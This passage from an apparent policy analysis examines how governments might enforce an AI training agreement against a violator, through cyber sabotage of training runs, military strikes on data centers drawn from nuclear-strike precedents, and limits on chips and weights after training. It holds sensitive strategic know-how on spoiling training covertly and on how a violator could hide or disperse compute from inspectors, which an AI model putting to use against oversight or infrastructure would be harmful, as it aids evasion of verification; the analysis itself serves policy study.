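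Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that this account ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that the trade-off applies wherever an operation relies on secret exploitation, and that such operations tend to be less effective the more important and urgent the goal. Stopping a forbidden training run would be both important and urgent.

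Five operations by one country against another cannot establish a general rule, and the most successful sabotage may still be secret. The five also took place before AI models could do much of a hacker's work. These models could considerably shorten the months of preparation, but they also help defenders find weaknesses first. The Ukrainian cases are therefore stronger evidence that preparation matters than that it always takes at least three months.

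### Access gained before the violation

States could do much of the preparation before anyone breaks the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to build up their means of attacking AI projects in advance, and an attack could then take minutes to carry out. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. It also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments later blamed Russia. Viasat, the network's owner, had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. The attackers chose when to strike, and some of the damage took weeks to repair. A response to a confirmed violation would need both the control over timing and the lasting damage.

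Hackers who already had access could interrupt the 90-day run in the earlier example on the day governments decided to attack. If they had to start from nothing and needed three months, as in the fastest Ukrainian case, the run would be over long before they were ready.

States do seek access to networks before they need it. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese government hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years and were preparing for attacks in a future crisis. The parties to an AI agreement would have to gain similar access to each other's data centers while both were complying. A government that discovered such an intrusion could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to check for violations, steal models or disable the site when starting its own breakout.

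Attackers also have to maintain their access, because operators patch software, replace machines and change passwords. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 secret software weaknesses and ways to exploit them. The weaknesses stayed secret for almost seven years on average, but a quarter lasted a year and a half or less. Access to a particular data center could easily end sooner, since its owner may install new chips and software every year or two.

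If access lasts L months on average and takes p months to regain, a government has it for a share

L ÷ (L + p)

of the time. Suppose access lasts 12 months. If regaining it takes three months, the government can attack at once 80 percent of the time. If it takes 19 months, as long as the 2015 operation against the power grid, the figure falls to 39 percent. Long preparation therefore makes it less likely that a quick response will be available at all. A second, independent route into the site would help, although each additional intrusion is another one that the other side might discover.

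When the other parties confirm a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, they may be learning of the building for the first time. They could not have prepared access to it before then, so the months of preparation would all count as execution time. The exception is a violation that hackers discovered from inside the project's own network. The accuser might then be able to attack at once, but it could lose its best source of information by doing so and have no way of checking whether the attack had worked.

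Declared data centers are easier to study in advance. Even an operation that took three months from scratch could interrupt a five-month run on 100,000 chips there if the other parties confirmed the violation within the first two months and decided quickly.

### Why an interrupted run usually continues

Large training runs are often interrupted without sabotage. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 report. Of these, 419 were unexpected. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of that time training, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes of training time on average.

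Later systems recover even better. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google says that when some of its chips failed, training continued on the others at about 97 percent of normal speed. The switch took tens of seconds, and over the whole run the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 percent productive time for a three-month job on 9,600 chips.

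Checkpoints make this possible. If the project saves one every c hours and needs r hours to restart, an interruption at a random moment costs on average

c ÷ 2 + r

hours. With hourly checkpoints and a three-hour restart, that is three and a half hours. A saboteur who managed this every day would stretch a 29-day run to 34 days. Doubling its length would take an interruption about every seven hours, and each new one would give the project's engineers another chance to find the intruder.

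These systems protect against accidents, which seldom affect every machine at once or delete the saved copies. An intelligent attacker could do more damage. The table shows how different kinds of damage at the end of day 15 would affect a 29-day run. It uses the ten days Maersk needed to restore its computers and the share of centrifuges Iran lost at Natanz.

| Result of the attack | New end of the run |
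|---|---|
| The job stops, but the machines and checkpoints survive | Day 29, a few hours late |
| The project loses 11.5 percent of its chips and has no spares | Day 31 |
| All the site's software needs reinstalling, but a recent checkpoint survives | Day 39 |
| All the site's software needs reinstalling and no checkpoint survives | Day 54 |

The last two rows differ by 15 days because of a single checkpoint file. The staff could copy it to a few disks every day and lock the disks in a cupboard. Any project that feared sabotage would presumably do so.

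Fear of another attack could cause a longer delay than the damage itself. A project that restarts before finding out how the intruders got in may lose the next week's work too. In November 2010 Iran briefly halted enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason, and Albright and colleagues wondered whether it was trying to remove Stuxnet. A cautious director might spend weeks checking every machine in a training cluster, but one who expected a decisive advantage within days would probably restart despite the risk.

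### Spoiling a run without stopping it

A saboteur could also let training continue but make it fail. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that covert attacks could leave a rival with a disappointing model. Training results are hard to predict even when everything works, so the rival might blame bad luck or its own methods.

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 built to falsify the results of high-precision calculation software. According to The Hacker News (2026), its designers wanted all of a facility's computers to produce equally inaccurate results. The program is older than the known versions of Stuxnet, and researchers did not document it publicly until more than 20 years later.

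Sabotage of this kind can waste more time than an open attack. If it began on day 15 of the 29-day run and the project discovered it only at the end, the staff would have to return to the day-15 checkpoint and repeat two weeks of training. They would finish on day 43, four days later than if the attackers had forced them to reinstall everything. If they never discovered it, they might repeat the failure.

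But developers already look for such errors, because faulty chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google automatically repeated any step that looked suspicious, about 0.25 percent of all steps. About 6 percent of the repeats revealed a real hardware error. Nobody has published a test of how well such checks would work against a deliberate attack on a frontier run.

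The unpredictability that hides the sabotage also makes it hard for the saboteur to judge the result. The other parties might believe they had ruined a model that was only slightly worse, or that the project had already repaired. A government that wants to slow a competitor may accept this uncertainty, but one that fears a single dangerous model would need better evidence before giving up its other responses.

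### What a delay is worth

The delays in the table range from a few hours to 25 days, but a project that can keep doing research during a delay loses less time than that. In Lifland's forecast, described earlier, Anthropic's six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by two to three days. At that rate, ten days without a training run might postpone them by less than a day.

Other forecasts for the same kind of company give much longer delays, but for lasting restrictions. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied this proposal to the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays exceed the waiting period because the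 wait applies to each new model. They are still fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 percent cap on the computing power companies devote to improving AI would gain about a year if it began in January 2027. A saboteur would therefore achieve far more by depriving a project of most of its computing power for months than by interrupting its largest job. Hardly any known cyber operations had effects that lasted for months.

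A state's only project could lose more from a short interruption than Anthropic would. If a hidden project had 1,000 chips and its final run used all of them, no other computing could continue during an outage, so ten days without the cluster would delay the model by about ten days. The project might also have no earlier model of its own to help with research, though it could download one.

But a government that had requisitioned chips for a second site would lose only the time it took to copy a checkpoint and set up the software there. Sabotage would work best against a project that had put everything at one site, perhaps to keep it secret.

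Even a short delay can be useful if another response is nearly ready. In Gan's model, sabotage that reliably held the follower back for a month would make up for a month's delay in the leader's restart. A ten-day delay would be small compared with American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei put at rarely more than 6 to 12 months in the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces. It would be almost long enough for the draft agreement's dispute procedure, which takes about 11.5 days on optimistic assumptions. But a government whose data center has just been attacked may be unwilling to admit inspectors.

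## Military strikes: preparation, damage and recovery times

A government that cannot get into a hidden cluster's network could bomb the building instead. Bombing can destroy chips as well as data. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear facilities, which are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann observes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. For three of these attacks, the public record covers both the time beforehand and the target's recovery. Damaged data centers have also provided evidence since March 2026.

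### Years of preparation, minutes of bombing

In 1975 Iraq agreed to buy Osirak, a French research reactor. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israel spent years trying to persuade France and Italy to stop helping Iraq. Its air force began planning a long-range strike in 1977, and the cabinet approved one in principle in October 1980. On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes.

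Syria's reactor, at Al Kibar in the eastern desert, was destroyed much sooner after its discovery. In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside the building. Israel asked the United States to bomb it, but President Bush declined in July, partly because the CIA had little confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program. Israel's security cabinet approved a strike on September 5, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that night.

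The hardest target in Iran was Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. American specialists began studying it in 2009 and spent years helping to develop a bomb that could reach it. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. On June 22, American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan after flying about 18 hours from Missouri.

| Target | First evidence | Approval | Strike | Delay to the weapons program |
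|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq | 1975 | October 1980, in principle | June 7, 1981 | Disputed, from none to 15 years |
| Al Kibar, Syria | March 2007 | September 5, 2007 | September 6, 2007 | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | 2002 for Natanz | June 2025 | June 22, 2025 | About six months |

If Israel was sure of its evidence in March 2007, its decision time was six months and its execution time a few hours. It may not have needed that long to decide. Israel wanted to destroy both reactors before they began operating, since bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material, and it used much of the time this allowed. With a shorter deadline, Israel might have decided faster, but it would also have had less time to plan and rehearse. Its pilots had practiced for over nine months before the attack on Osirak.

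### Did the attack on Osirak delay Iraq?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, credited the attack on the Osiraq reactor with delaying Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, arguing that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb.

An advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, which would take seven and a half months to produce enough for one bomb. It would take 15 months at France's estimate of 4 kilograms a year, two and a half years at Iraq's own estimate of 2, and five years at the CIA's estimate of 1. The US Congressional Research Service thought that 10 to 30 years was more likely, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. The longest estimate is almost 50 times the shortest, so the delay that an analyst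 attributes to the strike depends mostly on which estimate they accept.

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. According to Reiter, producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in a building where French technicians worked every day. If they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel. Critics, including former IAEA official Roger Richter, expected inspections to fail. They thought Iraq could produce plutonium between visits, and Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed at the site during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

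Historians also disagree about whether the attack started Iraq's weapons program. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that it triggered a secret program. Reiter dates the order to build a weapon earlier, to December 1979, but agrees that Saddam committed more resources after the attack and hid the work. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The strike may therefore have slowed Iraq's technical progress while making its government more determined to build a weapon.

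By contrast, no public evidence shows that Syria tried to rebuild its reactor, which North Korea had helped it construct. This fits a pattern that Braut-Hegghammer proposes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, in which a state that has only begun to build a nuclear industry may find rebuilding too costly, while one that has mastered the technology can recover sooner and has more reason to try. With so few cases, this is only a plausible hypothesis. By the same reasoning, the United States and China would be the most likely to resume AI development after a strike, because they have the most researchers, chips and experience.

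### Six months gained in Iran

President Trump said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. The first report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that the agency had low confidence in this report, as is usual for damage assessments made within days. In early July, a Pentagon spokesman put the setback at one to two years. Vice President Vance first suggested that Iran had moved its enriched uranium, but other senior officials later said that it had stayed at the bombed sites.

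The best later estimate is that the strikes delayed Iran by about six months, which falls between the first estimates. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability*, US intelligence believed before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. That later estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two more months of war in which the United States and Israel mostly bombed conventional military targets.

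Some officials called Iran's nuclear program obliterated and others called it delayed because they were talking about different parts of it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. In written testimony in March 2026, US intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard said that nobody had detected any effort to restore enrichment, according to The Truth International. But the IAEA could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Since the attack, inspectors had seen the bombed sites only in satellite images. The images showed regular activity that the inspectors could not explain, Bloomberg reported in *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

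Enriched uranium resembles a training checkpoint because it preserves most of the work already done and its owner can move it before an attack. A checkpoint is far easier to move and copy, however. After bombing a data center, the other parties might know from satellite images that training had stopped there, but not whether the violator could resume it elsewhere from a saved checkpoint.

Iran's nuclear knowledge also survived the strikes. In Jacobson's *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'* (2026), Richard Nephew of Columbia University estimates that Iran could probably build a nuclear weapon in a couple of years even if it had to start from scratch. Matthew Bunn of Harvard thinks that two attacks within a year have probably made Iran's leaders more eager to have one.

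### The data centers hit in 2026

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers on March 1, 2026, one day after the United States and Israel began their second war against it. Drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Iran was already at war and evidently had its weapons in range and its targets chosen, so it could decide quickly.

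The drones damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. Amazon divides each region into zones that can take over from one another, but the attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. Standard recovery plans assume that only one zone fails at a time, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

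Repairs took much longer than Amazon first hoped. During the April truce, after another drone strike on the Bahrain site (Tom's Hardware reported the last attack in early April), Amazon expected repairs to take several months. On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, it said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. It was still replacing equipment and gave no date for full service. Most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach, as Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

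A secret training run would stop just as suddenly if it lost power. The repair time is less certain. Amazon had little reason to rush equipment and staff to a place that Iran might attack again, since it could serve its customers from elsewhere. A government that expected a decisive advantage from one model would hurry, and might accept a makeshift repair that no commercial customer would tolerate. But repairs could also take longer, because the bombs and missiles that a major power could use usually carry much more explosive than attack drones.

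### What is slow to replace

Data center fires help distinguish the effects of losing power from those of losing equipment. In October 2022, a battery fire at a data center near Seoul cut power to about 32,000 servers used by Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Most of the machines survived, and Kakao restored its services in a little over five days. In March 2021, a fire at the French company OVHcloud destroyed a whole building in Strasbourg, and undamaged servers next door stayed off for more than a week. After a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon in September 2025, South Korean officials needed about three weeks to restore half of the 709 systems that had gone down.

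Cooling equipment is an attractive target because much of it is outdoors. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data center fully offline. But an attack that spared the chips might keep it offline for only days or weeks, since companies rent out mobile chillers and generators.

Large power transformers are much slower to replace, and buyers in 2025 often waited two years or more for one. Repairs can be quicker. When gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, in 2013, the utility rerouted power around the substation and had it working again in 27 days.

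Destroying electrical transformers is more effective against large clusters than small ones. A server with eight H100s uses up to about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 1,000 chips needs roughly 1.5 megawatts including cooling. One or two truck-sized diesel generators could supply that. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs around 150 megawatts, and its owner could not easily replace a destroyed substation with generators. Bombing the power supply is therefore a better way to stop the five-month run on 100,000 chips than the 29-day run on 1,000.

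An attacker would have to destroy the smaller project's chips to delay it for long. The violator could replace them faster if it had spare chips or could seize some from companies. Smugglers could probably also supply the small number needed quickly. But the new chips would still need a building with suitable power, cooling and networking, and engineers would have to connect and test them.

### Spare clusters, dispersal and tunnels

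A violator that expected an attack could prepare for it. If a strike leaves a share s of the project's chips working, and the run still needed R days of training at full speed, it will now need

R ÷ s

days, plus any time spent restarting. The table applies this to a strike at the end of day 15 of the 29-day run, when R is 14. It assumes that a recent checkpoint survives and that restarting takes one day on remaining sites or three days on a spare cluster.

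| Result of the strike | New end of the run |
|---|---|
| The project has a spare cluster of the same size | Day 32 |
| Power fails for five days, but the chips survive | Day 34 |
| The project loses one of four equal sites | Day 35 |
| The project has a spare cluster half the size | Day 46 |
| The project loses two of three equal sites | Day 58 |
| The project loses its only cluster and needs six months to replace it | About day 210 |

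The same successful strike could thus delay the model by three days or by six months, and an attacker would probably not know which before launching it. There may be a second hidden building even after one is found, and bombing the first would warn the staff at the second to move.

Preparing for a strike has drawbacks for the violator. A spare cluster doubles the number of chips it has to hide, and spreading one run over several sites slows the training. A bunker takes longer to build but gives more protection. Israel had no bomb that could reach Iran's mountain plant at Fordow. The United Arab Emirates began considering underground data centers after the 2026 attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But underground chips still need cooling, and an attacker could target the cooling outlets, power lines or tunnel entrances.

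The evidence is fairly favorable to using military force against a single training run. If the attacker knows where a project's only site is, a strike can stop the computation within minutes of arriving and keep it from resuming there for weeks or months. No cyberattack described earlier combined such speed with such lasting damage.

Only the Syrian strike seems to have ended a whole program, and that program depended on a single foreign-designed reactor. Repeated attacks might keep a more capable state from rebuilding, but the attacker would have to find each new site and be willing to continue for years. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes are a lasting solution and thinks they work best alongside an effort to address the target's reasons for wanting the weapon.

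### From confirmation to launch

A cruise missile fired from 1,000 kilometers away arrives in a little over an hour. A strike can be this fast only if the attacker has already found the target, chosen the weapon and moved it within range. An aircraft carrier sailing from California to the western Pacific at 20 knots needs about 12 days, or 40 percent of the 29-day run.

Finding the target may take longer. Inspectors might deduce from missing chips that a hidden cluster exists without learning where it is, so they could confirm a violation well before a strike was possible. Even with an address, planners would need to know which part of the building held the chips, how deep they were and who else worked there. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI data centers far from cities, which would reduce the number of people a strike might kill, but a government running a secret project might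 prefer a crowded district to deter a strike.

Getting legal authority has seldom delayed a strike by much. The draft agreement permits force as a last resort. Outside such an agreement, the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Yet Israel and the United States struck Iraq, Syria and Iran without the Security Council's approval. The Council unanimously condemned the attack on the Osirak reactor 12 days after the reactor was destroyed. A US president who orders a strike has to notify Congress within 48 hours and can do so after the strike.

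Allies can make an operation harder without stopping it. In April 1986, when the United States bombed Libya in response to an attack on a Berlin nightclub, France and Spain refused to let American aircraft fly over their territory. The bombers took off from Britain and flew around both countries, refueling several times on the way. The strike still took place ten days after the nightclub attack. A country that needed an ally's air bases to reach its target would not have had this kind of alternative if the ally refused.

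Governments with forces nearby have usually needed one to two weeks to retaliate. The 2018 strikes on Syria came a week after the chemical attack on Douma, and India struck Pakistan in May 2025, 15 days after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. To stop a 29-day run before it ended, the other parties would have to confirm it by day 22 if they responded as quickly as in Syria, or by day 14 if they took as long as India. Both retaliations followed killings that the public could see, and leaders might hesitate longer over an illegal computation that had not yet harmed anyone.

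### A violator with nuclear weapons

Israel and the United States both had nuclear weapons when they attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran, and none of the three could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer points out that the earlier attacks also targeted states suspected of wanting a nuclear option, not enemies about to acquire a weapon. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program during the Cold War but never did, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If the United States or China violated an AI agreement, the other would be considering an attack on a country with hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads.

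Nuclear weapons do not make a country immune to conventional attack. India attacked Pakistan in 2025, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to destroy or damage long-range bombers at several Russian air bases. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But India and Pakistan had exchanged air strikes before, and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for three years and took about 18 months to prepare its operation. A strike on an American or Chinese data center would more likely be the first act of a war between the two countries, a risk that neither has taken over any dispute since both acquired nuclear weapons.

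The times from past strikes therefore apply only in part to a strike on China. Missiles would fly as fast as they did in Syria, and damaged chillers would take about as long to replace. But air defenses would be much stronger, so the attacker might need to hit radars and missile batteries first, which would require more forces and preparation and mean a larger war. The attacker would also have to expect to lose data centers of its own, since Iran, a far weaker country than China, needed only a day to hit Amazon's.

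No past case shows how long a government would take to accept those risks. It might decide in days if it believed the rival's model would soon leave it defenseless, or spend all 29 days looking for an alternative, especially if its intelligence agencies could not rule out other sites.

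## Release and use records: what can be done after training ends

If governments spend all 29 days looking for an alternative and the training run finishes, no sanction, shutdown or missile can undo the training. But the violator still has to use the model to get what it wanted.

### What changes when training ends

A finished model is much easier to hide than the project that produced it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common size for running models, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. They would fit on a pocket-sized disk, and the 10-gigabit connection in the earlier cloud example could copy them in about 19 minutes. A training checkpoint of the same model would be almost 30 times as large.

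Once a copy of the model is stored elsewhere, destroying the training cluster no longer destroys the model. Using the model at scale still takes chips, electricity, staff and time, and the other parties can attack or restrict most of these. They now have to act before the first harmful use, which is harder to predict than the end of a training run.

### How soon a finished model could matter

Developers' own waiting periods give some idea of the time available after training ends. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists speed limits on AI that improves AI among five principles for legislation. One limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, before a company uses a new model in its own research. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. Neither wait would stop a company from selling the model or using it for other work in the meantime.

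OpenAI divides a model's life into research, staff use and release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated test environments for research, close monitoring of staff use, and protection against misuse after release. How long a review takes depends on what the testers find. In July 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited staff use revealed kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

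A careful developer might therefore take anywhere from two weeks to three months between finishing a model and using it without restriction in research. A violator in a hurry would skip most of this, because waiting gives the other parties more time to respond and no regulator will punish a secret project for cutting its tests short. The violator can also start testing checkpoints before training ends. Even companies that worry about the risks are reluctant to wait alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, complains that Amodei will not adopt the wait of 60 to 90 days without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

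If the violator skips the tests, its model could fail in unexpected ways and damage its own systems. A government that feared this might wait a few days, but other governments could hardly count on that delay.

The waits are also weak evidence of how long a model takes to have a large effect, because companies chose them for safety reasons. The intervals below are rough judgments for a model clearly better than anything the other parties have.

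| Use of the model | What it takes besides the weights | Likely time from completion to a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on many networks | A few dozen chips and a choice of targets | Days to weeks |
| Much faster AI research | Thousands of chips for AI agents and experiments | One to several months |
| Military or industrial superiority | Factories, equipment and trained people | A year or more |

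### Keeping the weights from spreading

Moonshot AI began offering its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on October 23, 2026. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the company had promised to publish the weights by November 4, which it did. During those 12 days, Moonshot or the Chinese government could still have kept the model on the company's own computers. Afterwards, the site hosting the weights could have deleted them, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

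Any safeguard therefore has to be in place before the weights are published. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The company says this reduced the model's hacking skills. Someone with the weights and enough chips may be able to train those skills back in.

Other companies can quickly start using published weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in August.

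A violator seeking a decisive advantage would at first have as much reason as its accusers to keep its model's weights secret. The weights could still spread through theft or a deal with an ally. A government about to lose its chips might also publish the weights out of spite, or threaten to do so as a bargaining tactic.

To verify that a model had not spread, inspectors would have to account for every disk and network connection at the site since the first useful checkpoint. If they arrive after training ends, they are probably too late to do this. The realistic aim is then to prevent publication, which is possible only while the violator prefers to keep the model secret.

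Scher and colleagues give up on preventing the use of weights once they are public and rely instead on the draft's limit on post-training, which takes far more chips than running a model.

### How long a lead stays exclusive

Even if the weights never leak, competitors may build something as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for several open models. The lag runs from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched the open model's score on the same index to the day the open model's weights became public. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

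Other measures give similar averages. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months. For a single model, the result can depend heavily on the test. Raschka's comparison puts a Claude model 64 days ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Willison reports that Kimi scored higher than the same Claude model on another index.

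These figures probably understate how long a leader has exclusive use of its capabilities, because companies may have had equally good private models before releasing anything. They also come from a market in which everyone is free to train models. Under an agreement that worked, compliant developers would not catch up in four months, or at all, so the violator's model would stay exclusive until rivals resumed their own development or others obtained the weights.

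### Limiting the chips that run it

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1.4 terabytes fit on 18 of them. Three servers of eight chips each would also leave room for the model's working memory. At 24 chips per copy, a government with 1,000 H100s could run 41 copies.

Each copy can serve many agents at once, where an agent is one instance of the model working on its own task. The number depends on chip speed, which is assumed here. An H100 produces about 240 tokens a second if it runs at 5 percent of its top speed, the low end of Denain and Wu's main range for reinforcement learning, and each token takes two operations per active parameter. If an agent needs 50 tokens a second, one copy on 24 chips supports about 114 agents. The last column of the table shows the time for a job that 1,000 chips would finish in 30 days.

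| H100 chips | Copies of the model | Agents at once | Time for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,166 | 475,000 | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 41 | 4,700 | 30 days |
| 500 | 20 | 2,300 | 62 days |
| 250 | 10 | 1,100 | 123 days |
| 24 | 1 | 110 | 3.4 years |

Halving the chips halves the work done per day, so the job takes slightly more than twice as long, because some chips are left over. This assumes that the agents can divide the work freely, as they could when searching millions of lines of code for security flaws. If each step depends on the one before, 24 chips might finish almost as soon as 1,000. Limiting chips therefore works well for slowing a large research program but poorly for preventing a single clever attack.

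A late response can still be useful after training ends. Taking away half the violator's chips a month later still halves the work it can do from then on. An export ban also starts to matter, because the violator will want more chips every month. A Chinese violator would have alternatives to Nvidia, though. Huawei has announced that two of its systems can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode.

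The other parties would have to verify where the violator's chips are and what they are running. The draft agreement would help them verify the chips' location by requiring each party to register its large clusters, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

Checking what the chips are running would be harder, because permitted data centers would be running older models all day and inspectors would need to know which weights each machine had loaded. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on the use of a dangerous model would have to be more invasive than their limits on training.

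Small sites are another problem. Chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. The violator could therefore split its 1,000 chips among 41 buildings, each using about 36 kilowatts with cooling. Scher and colleagues expect clusters that small to be difficult to find.

The draft's cap on unmonitored clusters offers some protection, because it limits memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, slightly too little for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the format assumed here. Storing each parameter in three bits instead of four would shrink the model to 1,050 gigabytes, small enough to fit, but would probably reduce its quality.

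For a project like the 30-day job, the limit would have to take effect within a week or two to prevent most of the work. That is feasible for rented chips and declared data centers if governments have prepared, but probably not for 41 hidden rooms.

### Stopping it from training a successor

The violator may find its new model most valuable for building a better one. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of waiting before such use. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström calculates that 14-day waits over six generations would total 84 days, which he considers hopelessly short.

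Like the forecast by Gould and Bostock, both calculations apply the wait to every new model. A one-time interruption after a violator's first model would gain less time, perhaps little more than the length of the interruption. The forecast still suggests that the first few weeks of research use are worth trying to prevent, since whatever the violator learns in them also speeds up its later research.

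One of the two activities that verification would have to cover is training the successor, which would need approval if it used more than 10²² FLOP and would occupy many chips for days or weeks. The other parties could again use every response to a training run, and this time they would know whom to watch. The second run could be fairly short, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, which raised its score on the company's test of long coding tasks from 56 to 61 percent.

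The other activity is research on better methods, which inspectors would find much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues plan to check their restrictions on research through interviews and whistleblowers, and think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If AI agents did most of the research, a violator might need to tell only a few dozen loyal people about it.

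### Surrender or supervised storage

The other parties might instead offer to lift sanctions or restore chip supplies if the violator gave up the model. They would then have to verify that the violator had kept no copy, which no inspection can establish. A disk holding a copy would be far easier to hide than Iran's enriched uranium, which inspectors could not account for after the 2025 strikes.

The parties would do better to pay the violator for steps they can check. The violator could move its chips to monitored sites, or destroy some of them under supervision. It could also agree to run the model only where inspectors from both sides can see each use. A secret copy of the model would then be worth less, because the violator would have few undeclared chips to run it on.

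Handing over a copy of the model could still be useful, even if other copies remain. Under the draft, a party conducting an approved run must give the technical body the final model on request, and the same rule could apply to a model from a forbidden run after a settlement. Experts could then test what the model can do and warn the people who would have to defend against it. But this would also give more parties access to a dangerous model, including the accuser.

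A deal to surrender the model would have to come before the violator had trained a successor, or the violator would be giving up an obsolete model. That allows perhaps one to three months, which is fast for arms control diplomacy. The violator also has to believe that it will gain more from the deal than from keeping the model, so an offer would be more persuasive if the other parties had already shut down many of its chips.

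### Preparing defenses

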